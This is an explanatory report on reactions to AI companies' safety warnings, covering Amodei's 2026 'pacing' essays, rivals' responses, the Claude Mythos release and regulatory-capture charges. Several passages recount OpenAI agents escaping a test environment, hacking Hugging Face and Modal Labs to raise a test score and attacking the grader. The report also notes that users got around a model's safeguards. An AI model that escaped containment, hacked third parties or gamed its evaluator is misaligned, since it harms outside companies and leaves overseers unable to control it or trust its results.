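# How politicians, investors and the public react to AI companies' safety warnings

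## What AI companies have warned of, and when

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have warned for years that their own technology could do great harm. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave an early warning in 2019 about a program that could write a passable news story. By September 2026 the head of its rival Anthropic was asking the whole industry to slow down, while Anthropic prepared for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Politicians, investors and voters disagree about these warnings. Some think they are sincere and want to act on them. Others see them as marketing, as needless alarm that harms the country, or as empty statements from companies that don't change what they do.

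### What counts as a warning

A developer warning is a public statement by an AI company or its representative that the kind of AI the company builds could cause serious harm. Most warnings concern frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability reached so far.

Deciding who speaks for a company takes some judgement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, usually publishes his most important messages as essays on his own website, as Weinberg observes in *AI's 'Pacing' Obsession Misses Real Political Problem*. Amodei wrote the most important of these essays, in September 2026, in his personal capacity, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. But in that essay he commits Anthropic to a new policy, which only someone speaking for the company could do, so it counts as a warning from the company. A researcher who resigns and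 denounces the company does not speak for it, however well informed the criticism.

People often confuse developer warnings with product announcements because the same capability can feature in both. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cites Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview as proof that frontier models endanger cybersecurity. The claim that models like it could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure is a warning, whereas a boast about how well it finds software flaws would be a product announcement.

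Predictions about jobs are harder to separate from safety warnings. Amodei has repeatedly said that AI may displace workers on a large scale, and he explains in the June essay that he does so to give governments and businesses time to adapt. He counts economic disruption among AI's serious risks. But job losses may happen when AI works as its buyers hope, whereas the dangers discussed here come from a system that escapes control or a person who uses it for crime or war. People can also believe that AI will replace accountants and still find warnings of human extinction absurd.

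Companies also disclose some risks because the law requires them to. A company that offers shares to the American public must file a prospectus, a legal document that tells buyers about the offering and its risks. Lawyers draft the risk section partly as protection, since investors can sue over an important risk that the company left out. Unlike a developer warning, this disclosure is mandatory, so the dangers it lists are weak evidence of what the executives believe.

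### Who speaks, and to whom

Most of the warnings come from three companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. The company has since presented itself as the champion of cautious development (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*). OpenAI speaks mainly through its chief executive, Sam Altman. The public voice of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has been Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported his departure as chief executive in early August 2026.

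AI companies address their warnings to three audiences, who can respond in different ways. Legislators and governments can write rules. Investors can buy or sell shares in the company that gives the warning, its suppliers or its rivals. The public can vote, and use or refuse the products.

### From GPT-2 to the summer of 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text a user gave it. The company published only a small version, warning that people might use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

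In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the statement, which included no measures for reducing the risk.

Amodei's essays proposed measures that grew stricter during 2026. The first, *The Adolescence of Technology*, appeared on 26 January, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. Semafor reports that it warned of AI systems that seize power, autocratic states that use AI for repression, and individuals who use it to make biological weapons. Amodei criticised "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024 in language borrowed from religion and science fiction. But he also wrote that "we are considerably closer to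 real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He called for controls on chip exports to China, safety research, and rules that would make companies disclose more. He did not propose slowing down. Puel recalls that in January he considered a slowdown basically impossible, because autocracies would press on while democracies held back.

By June Amodei wanted binding rules. Anthropic had supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, reasoning that nobody yet knew what form the risks would take and that a detailed law might miss them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* Amodei says that stage is over. He compares frontier models to airplanes and asks for regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a set threshold of computing power for four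 dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. He adds that stronger measures might become necessary if AI comes to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft, but that it is too soon to write them.

On 4 June Anthropic also published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI with less and less human involvement. The report said this could be as little as two years away, according to *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from China's Fudan University. The Fudan paper interprets the report as a call for leading laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause, which goes further than Amodei's own proposals that month. It adds that Anthropic had reportedly filed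 confidentially for its IPO only days before, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion.

In mid-July, Hassabis, then still chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a body to set AI standards, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without supervision) had broken out of a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. They had then hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training. He later told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development",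 to give society time to harden its defenses.

In this debate, pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The word spread through *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that staff of the leading companies published on 28 July. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories at first, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao; the total later reached 1,386. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to use those tools.

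On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a model. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces posts in which Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people developing the technology sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Coxon insisted that these fears were not a marketing stunt and that executives tone them down for the press. The first post had 172 million views when Mok copied it. The posts were not a developer warning by the definition above, but they made the timing of the next one, four days later, awkward.

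### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for alarm, one of which is the speed of AI progress. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI itself increasingly builds the next generation of AI. If nobody checks this process, he warns, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

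His other reason is the Hugging Face incident. In Amodei's account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to break into the "grader", the system that scored its performance. Amodei concedes that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that behaved just as badly but was more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The break-ins are documented, but the timeline is Amodei's own judgement about how fast capabilities will grow. He does not treat the incident as OpenAI's failure alone, because similar but less severe incidents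 had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Amodei now supports slowing down, but he thought the idea made little sense in 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, called for a pause in training the largest models. He objected then that nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were too weak to seriously deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world, and studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would let researchers make enough progress on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) to greatly reduce the danger.

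The plan has three steps. Anthropic is committing to the first immediately, whatever its rivals do. It will admit a team of embedded evaluators from outside the company, such as the research group METR, and give them the kind of access that employees have. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of finished models and of the training process behind them. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. He thinks the first step makes the others verifiable, because without inspectors no company could know whether a rival was keeping a promise to slow down. He wants governments to require the same of every frontier company.

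In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can violate antitrust law. The third step would extend coordination to authoritarian governments as far as possible, and Amodei acknowledges the problem of verifying compliance. The steps need not come strictly in order.

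Amodei calls for slowing AI but does not ask anyone to stop training models. He says pacing does not mean halting technical progress, and writes that "Progress will still seem fast." Anthropic does not promise in the plan to slow down alone. Its one unilateral commitment concerns inspection, while limits on speed depend on an agreement among companies, and the plan's three steps do not quantify those limits. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown could preserve both the United States' lead in AI and the companies' commercial advantage. Puel thought this was the first time a laboratory had committed to unilateral measures of this kind, and called the measures modest.

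### What the rivals endorsed

The other companies replied the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, and described their new stance as putting safety over growth, even at a cost. The three rival executives' statements commit them to rather less than that.

Altman went furthest. In a post that Reece (2026) quotes in *Pacing the frontier*, he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. He called Amodei's first step, giving independent evaluators employee-like access, a great idea and promised that OpenAI would do the same. He did not say who the evaluators would be or when they would start, and in the post he promised nothing about limits on speed or coordination with other governments. According to Gibson, he also told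 employees that the company was considering slowing its development of AI tools.

Hassabis wrote that the details needed refining but that the "direction is correct", as Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported. He endorsed the aim but left himself room to reject any particular part of the plan. He had also left the chief executive's post more than a month earlier, though White still called him chief executive in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. His statement therefore may not amount to a pledge by Google.

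Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right". Gibson reports that Musk then reminded readers of his own earlier warnings and claimed that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work) is a greater risk to humanity than nuclear weapons. In these posts, Musk strongly endorsed the diagnosis but did not mention evaluators at xAI or any change in how fast the company builds.

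White reports that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, supported independent safety evaluation but wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster and objected to leaving control with "a handful of entities".

Anthropic was already preparing its IPO when the essay appeared, as *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that week. The company listed its shares on 19 November, in the largest IPO on record. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary actions by Anthropic, including a delay to its next training run. According to the outline in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the principles range from risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators to a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

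## The view that the warnings are honest and should be acted on

Many people believe the warnings are honest. They think that the companies building frontier models have seen real danger and cannot remove it by themselves, so governments should step in. The companies' executives say this, and many of their employees and some outside researchers agree. Amodei wrote in November that AI development has reached its "most treacherous stretch" and that the industry must "slow down enough to navigate it safely" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

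### What developers see before anyone else

A developer works with a model before the public does and sees test results that it may never publish. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so nobody could have discovered the danger by trying OpenAI's products. *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (Shontell, 2026) reports that the incident surprised even Altman, whose reaction was "Okay, we're in a different league now".

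Altman gave that interview on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay appeared. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that Altman said OpenAI's most advanced unreleased models were so powerful that they needed more safety work before the company went further. He did not think OpenAI could "push much further on capabilities" until it got better at understanding what a model is doing and at making it follow its users' intent. But he also told Shontell that Astra, the flagship model already on sale, posed no existential danger.

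In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models grow more capable in a predictable way as developers use more computing power. A company that knows how much computing power its next model will get can therefore guess roughly how capable the model will be. He writes that people who wanted to handle AI responsibly "could see clearly where the exponential was going", while those who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like "the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency".

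Some of the companies' staff are blunter than their bosses. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Oreskovic reports that Hubinger put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade.

It is harder to tell how many colleagues share that fear. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a count of the signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* as of the evening of 28 July. Based on LinkedIn headcounts, they made up 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The letter was only hours old, and the organizers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so a missing name means little. Still, Coxon wrote about what "the people building AI" believe, and most of them have not said publicly what they think.

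### Why a worried company keeps building

Executives who warn about AI say they keep building it because they face a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. If one slows down alone, the other takes its customers and its best staff, and the dangerous model arrives almost as soon. If its rival slows down, it can gain by racing ahead. So each company races whatever it expects the other to do, although both would accept a binding rule that slowed them equally. A company in this position can build quickly and ask for regulation without contradicting itself.

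*Pacing the Frontier* describes the same trap, in which each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, was sceptical in September that any slowdown was happening, but he too thought that either everybody races or everybody agrees to slow, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*.

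Alaga and Schuett, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, had earlier proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. Such agreements raise antitrust problems, which is another reason the companies turn to governments.

A company can slow down alone to some degree, so the argument from competition explains less than its defenders sometimes suggest. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Competition may well still rule out a delay of a year.

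A company that only pretended to worry would also keep building and call for rules, so the details of the rules matter more than the call itself. In extracts that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect AI companies from liability. A company seeking protection might be expected to want roughly the opposite, a weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. Ortutay reports that Amodei also wants to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Since Anthropic builds some of the most capable models, it would be among the first companies affected by such a rule.

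### The duty to tell the public

The people who would suffer from an AI catastrophe never agreed to the risk, and they can't protect themselves from a danger they have not heard of. Anyone who knows of it therefore ought to tell them, even if doing so has drawbacks. Amodei defends his forecasts of job losses this way, and denies that he is trying to be a "prophet of doom". In September he wrote that Anthropic had kept informing the public about AI risks "even when this gets us accused of hype". He also argued for slowing down because society must have a say in how people use the technology and needs time to deliberate.

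Altman describes the duty mainly as a duty to resist investors. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports that he called OpenAI's own planned IPO "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and said it would not happen before 2027. He said he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he had to pause or stop AI development. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) sets out his proposed standard, under which OpenAI should not train or release a model unless it can make a credible safety case. This is an argument, backed by evidence, that people can monitor and control the model and that it does what they intend. He also thinks companies should report serious accidents more openly. A promise to defy investors is easy to make before it is tested, though postponing a share sale gives it a little more weight.

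Some commentators outside the companies believe the warnings come from a sincere sense of duty. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, a newsletter essay, rejects the suspicion that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position and portrays him as "someone unusually close to the frontier who feels a genuine obligation" to describe what is coming. This judgement of his character is based on how he writes, since he grants the strong points of opposing arguments and admits where he could be wrong.

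The duty is awkward for the people who invoke it, because a warning is not enough if the risk is high enough. Altman told Shontell that a 10% risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and insisted that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and never would. But Hubinger's estimate is above 10%, and Shontell puts Amodei's between 10% and 25%. These figures may cover different periods, so they do not directly contradict Altman. Still, someone who accepted both Altman's standard and Hubinger's estimate would find it hard to justify carrying on.

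Amodei answers that the risk is not a fixed number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. He believes that people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

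### The race to the top

If the risk depends on who builds AI and how, a careful company might do more good at the frontier than by staying out. Amodei calls this strategy the "race to the top", by which he means that a leading company can show that a responsible practice is compatible with commercial success, and that competition will then push its rivals to copy it. He does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

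Amodei gives an example from recruiting. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice it is known for. When one of them accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. He doesn't name the practices or the rivals in this passage, so readers have to trust his account.

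Amodei concedes "a real tension" in the strategy. It works best for the company in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as a race towards better safety, and he considers even the best current safety practice woefully inadequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that the strategy works to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for being first. And he worries that job candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

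The events of September let outsiders test whether a race to the top works as predicted. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, observes that within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators. The race to the top predicts that kind of response. But Altman said OpenAI had already been discussing pacing for weeks, and Coxon had attacked both companies only days earlier, so the essay may not have prompted the promise. Grech also points out that President Donald Trump then rejected the whole idea, and that neither Altman nor Musk had defended it by 17 September. The race produced a quick promise, but less willingness to stand by it under political pressure.

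### Agreement from people with no shares to sell

Scientists outside the companies have given similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work behind modern AI, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Bengio is a professor in Montreal, and Hinton had just left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers.

Other outsiders think the companies say too little. Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he accuses *Pacing the Frontier* of "softpedaling". He says experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, it would close immediately. Peter Wildeford, who studies AI policy, thought the letter read almost like "a call for help".

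So the fear can't be just an invention of the companies' marketing departments. Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. But the outsiders who share the fear are not wholly independent, because some used to work at the laboratories and they depend largely on the companies for information about the newest models. Independent scientists also disagree with one another. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has dismissed the fear of extinction for years.

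### What outsiders can check

The companies have published a fair amount of what they know, which matters because inside knowledge is a weak basis for public policy if the public has to take it on trust. In his September essay, Amodei links to an Anthropic risk report from August, a September report on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and the company's account of incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. OpenAI has written about AI's growing role in building AI. The Hugging Face break-in is the best documented case. METR published an investigation of it in August, and Shontell quotes the agents' internal logs, in which one agent wrote, "We've found other agents!"

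This evidence shows that models have misbehaved in ways nobody asked for. It tells outsiders much less about what the newest unreleased models can do, and Altman's warning rests on those capabilities. Anthropic redacted parts of its August risk report. Redaction can be justified, since details of a dangerous capability may help an attacker, but readers cannot tell whether material was removed for safety or because publishing it would have been inconvenient. Embedded evaluators could give outsiders more information. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with some, though how much the public learns will depend on what they are free to publish.

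Amodei accepts that the search for evidence must be able to prove him wrong. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, quotes him as saying that it must be honest enough to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger".

### Believing it and being right

Coxon's posts and Hubinger's reply are good evidence that some people at these companies are frightened, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone. Sincerity does not make a forecast more accurate, and people who expect AI to become enormously powerful are probably more likely to take a job building it.

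Insiders have both overestimated and underestimated what AI would do or be used for. OpenAI feared in 2019 that people would misuse GPT-2 on a large scale, and later reported no strong evidence that they had. But in 2026 Altman did not foresee the Hugging Face incident, and Fortune reports that he did not expect an OpenAI system to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, so soon. Developers can see what exists today because they have access to unreleased models, but that access did not make these people reliable judges of what would come next.

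Some of the warnings are easier to test than others. Amodei fears that a swarm of agents could become capable of seizing the internet within 6 to 12 months, which means between March and September 2027. The absence of an attack by then would not refute him, because he predicted a capability rather than an attack. Researchers would have to measure what the agents could do. Hubinger's estimate is even harder to check. He puts the risk at a little over 10%, so humanity would most likely survive the decade even if his estimate is right.

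*The Pacing of the Frontier*, another of Mowshowitz's newsletters, attributes most sincere disagreement about AI policy to different expectations of how fast AI will progress. Two honest people can look at the same incident and want different laws because one expects much stronger models within a year.

Some responses depend less on the forecast than others. Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as saying that he does not know whether or when a slowdown will be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Inspections and preparation have fairly small downsides if the danger turns out to be small. Limiting the speed of progress has larger downsides, since it would also delay the medical advances that Amodei expects from AI, so it requires more confidence that the danger is real and close.

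One can also believe Amodei without wanting him in charge. Karpf is willing to suppose that his concern is genuine, and concludes that readers should take him "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power". Amodei agrees with the principle, at least. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that by November he was warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

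## The view that the warnings serve the companies that give them

Critics who think Amodei is sincere, as Karpf does, can still ask how the warnings help his company. Some say the warnings are marketing, because calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful, which attracts customers, staff and investors. Others see an attempt at regulatory capture, in which the leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. They argue that the warnings frighten legislators into passing safety laws that only rich companies can afford to follow.

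People often accuse AI companies of using safety warnings both as marketing and for regulatory capture, but a company could be doing only one. Marketing works by influencing buyers, so it doesn't depend on a law being passed. Regulatory capture does require a law, but it could succeed even if customers never heard the warning.

### Danger as advertising

The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine calls the technique "business negging", after the backhanded insults some men use to get a woman's attention. Ingram, in *Anthropic’s new Mythos model*, repeats Levine's joke that Altman raised OpenAI's value to $150 billion by announcing that its product would wipe out humanity and that no one should let the company make it. Investors who believe that a program might be powerful enough to end the world will probably also believe that it can do commercial work, such as running a call centre.

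Researchers complained of hype as soon as OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019. Anima Anandkumar, who then directed machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused the company of spreading fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, titled a blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". OpenAI was still a nonprofit with no product on sale, but it set up a for-profit arm the next month and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July.

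The critics were right that GPT-2 itself did little harm. The misuse OpenAI had predicted came later, with better models. In May 2024 the company reported that covert propaganda campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models to write posts and comments, though they apparently did not gain much of an audience.

In a February 2021 essay called *You're Doing It Wrong*, the historian Lee Vinsel named a related complaint "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts a technology company's inflated claims and merely turns the promises into threats. People now use the word against AI companies, but Vinsel was writing mainly about academics and journalists. He worried that critics who warn of an all-powerful algorithm advertise it for free and neglect duller problems that already exist.

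In *The AI Con* (May 2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise an AI paradise and people who fear an AI apocalypse both expect AI to become enormously powerful. Bender and Hanna think this expectation is false, and that talk of extinction distracts from harm companies do now, such as surveillance and the poor treatment of workers who label training data. Their version of the view that warnings serve the companies depends on AI being much weaker than its makers claim, but a company can also benefit from publicizing a real danger.

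Altman, at least, was warning about AI before he had a model to sell. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The post may still have helped him attract staff and donors to OpenAI, which he helped found that December.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

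The charge that these warnings are marketing got its biggest test in spring 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Ingram reports that the company claimed Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave a group of partners access so they could repair important software first. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, and that Anthropic offered participants $100 million in credits for using the model.

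People understandably took this for an advertisement, since Anthropic was telling some of the world's largest companies that they needed its product to protect themselves, and giving them a free supply. Telecomlive's *Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s latest model that has everyone scared, as ‘Drama’* quotes a post in which LeCun dismissed the episode as "BS from self-delusion". That is a different accusation from marketing, since people who delude themselves are not lying. Jimmy Wales, the co-founder of Wikipedia, recalled the 1995 panic over a security tool called SATAN. One critic had compared it to "handing a gun to a 12-year-old", but the predicted disaster never came.

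Other sceptics questioned the model's abilities. Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement … was overblown*, objected that Anthropic had tested the model with a layer of protection switched off, which made its job easier than a real attacker's. He also thought it only incrementally better than earlier models. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, called its gains on a cybersecurity benchmark solid incremental progress. Mythos scored 83.1% and Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which also means that Mythos failed about half as often.

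LeCun was responding to a test by the security company AISLE. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models recovered much of the analysis behind the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But AISLE had given those models the relevant piece of code and hints about what to look for. All eight models recognised one flaw, but only one model fully recognised a subtler flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* (2026), by a security specialist with a background in penetration testing, describes a test in which another company, Semgrep, told older models which files to search but not what to look for. None of them found either flaw.

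Daniel Stenberg maintains cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. He called the AI model Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" after it found one minor flaw in cURL, where earlier AI tools had found a dozen or more. But people had already checked cURL unusually thoroughly. In the Firefox browser, a larger and more complicated program, Mythos found 271 of the 423 security flaws that the developers fixed in April.

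Some of the sceptics had interests of their own. AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who called Mythos marketing hype and relied mainly on AISLE's research, advises the company.

The British government's AI Security Institute, which had no model to sell, tested Mythos's hacking ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any at that level before April 2025. The institute also gave Mythos a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps against 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not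 say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company.

The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version of Mythos later completed all of the institute's simulations. In February 2026 the institute had estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that pace.

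So critics were wrong to say that the capability Anthropic described was imaginary. They had a better case that Mythos was not unique, because GPT-5.5 was already on sale to the public and was about as good at most hacking tasks. Mythos did do much better on one test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, taking full control of the system for 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, compared with only one or two for GPT-5.5.

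Two months after the announcement, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale as Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The release looked like proof that the danger had been a sales pitch. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson sympathises with the cynics, but he found Fable impressive enough to accept that the caution may have been justified. Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to give defenders time, and it added safeguards to Fable to block dangerous requests. Users apparently found a way around them soon after the release.

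Anthropic's sales figures do not show that fear increased its revenue. *Against credulous AI hype* quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin as saying that the company's annualised revenue more than tripled, from $9 billion to $30 billion, in the three months before it announced Mythos. Revenue then roughly doubled over the next four months, to about $65 billion in August. Thompson observes that AI companies lack the computing power to meet demand. If Anthropic was already selling nearly all its computing power, keeping Mythos off the market would have cost it less than it seemed to.

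### Safety rules as a weapon against rivals

The charge of regulatory capture starts from a weakness in the business of companies like Anthropic, which spend billions of dollars on a new model and soon face cheaper imitations. Many of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and most of those come from China. Thompson thinks investors are right to worry that the leading companies will never recover their costs if free models become good enough. A law that kept such models off the market would be worth a great deal to Anthropic.

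David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", made the charge famous in October 2025. He was responding to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had published the day before. Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds that they are alive, not just clothes on a chair. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said he was "deeply afraid".

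Parts of the speech seem to support both charges. Clark praised Anthropic's latest model as excellent at coding, then said that it sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool. He also said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". Someone who already suspected Anthropic of scaring people into regulation could read that as an admission that it was doing so.

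He asked for mild regulation of his own industry. He wanted people who worried about jobs to force AI companies to share economic data, and people who worried about dangerous systems to force those companies to publish what they knew. He did not propose licences or limits on open-weight models.

Sacks answered that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman, an early backer of OpenAI, took Anthropic's side, according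 to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

Anthropic replied formally a week after Sacks's post. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that the company would rather have one federal standard than many state laws, and had supported California's law only because Congress was too slow. He also argued that harming startups made no sense when Anthropic sold its models to tens of thousands of them. This answers only half of the charge, because Anthropic could want many startups to build apps on Claude and still want few to compete with it by training their own models.

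His better argument was that Anthropic had supported the law's exemption for smaller companies and had proposed an early version of it.

### Who pays under a $500 million threshold

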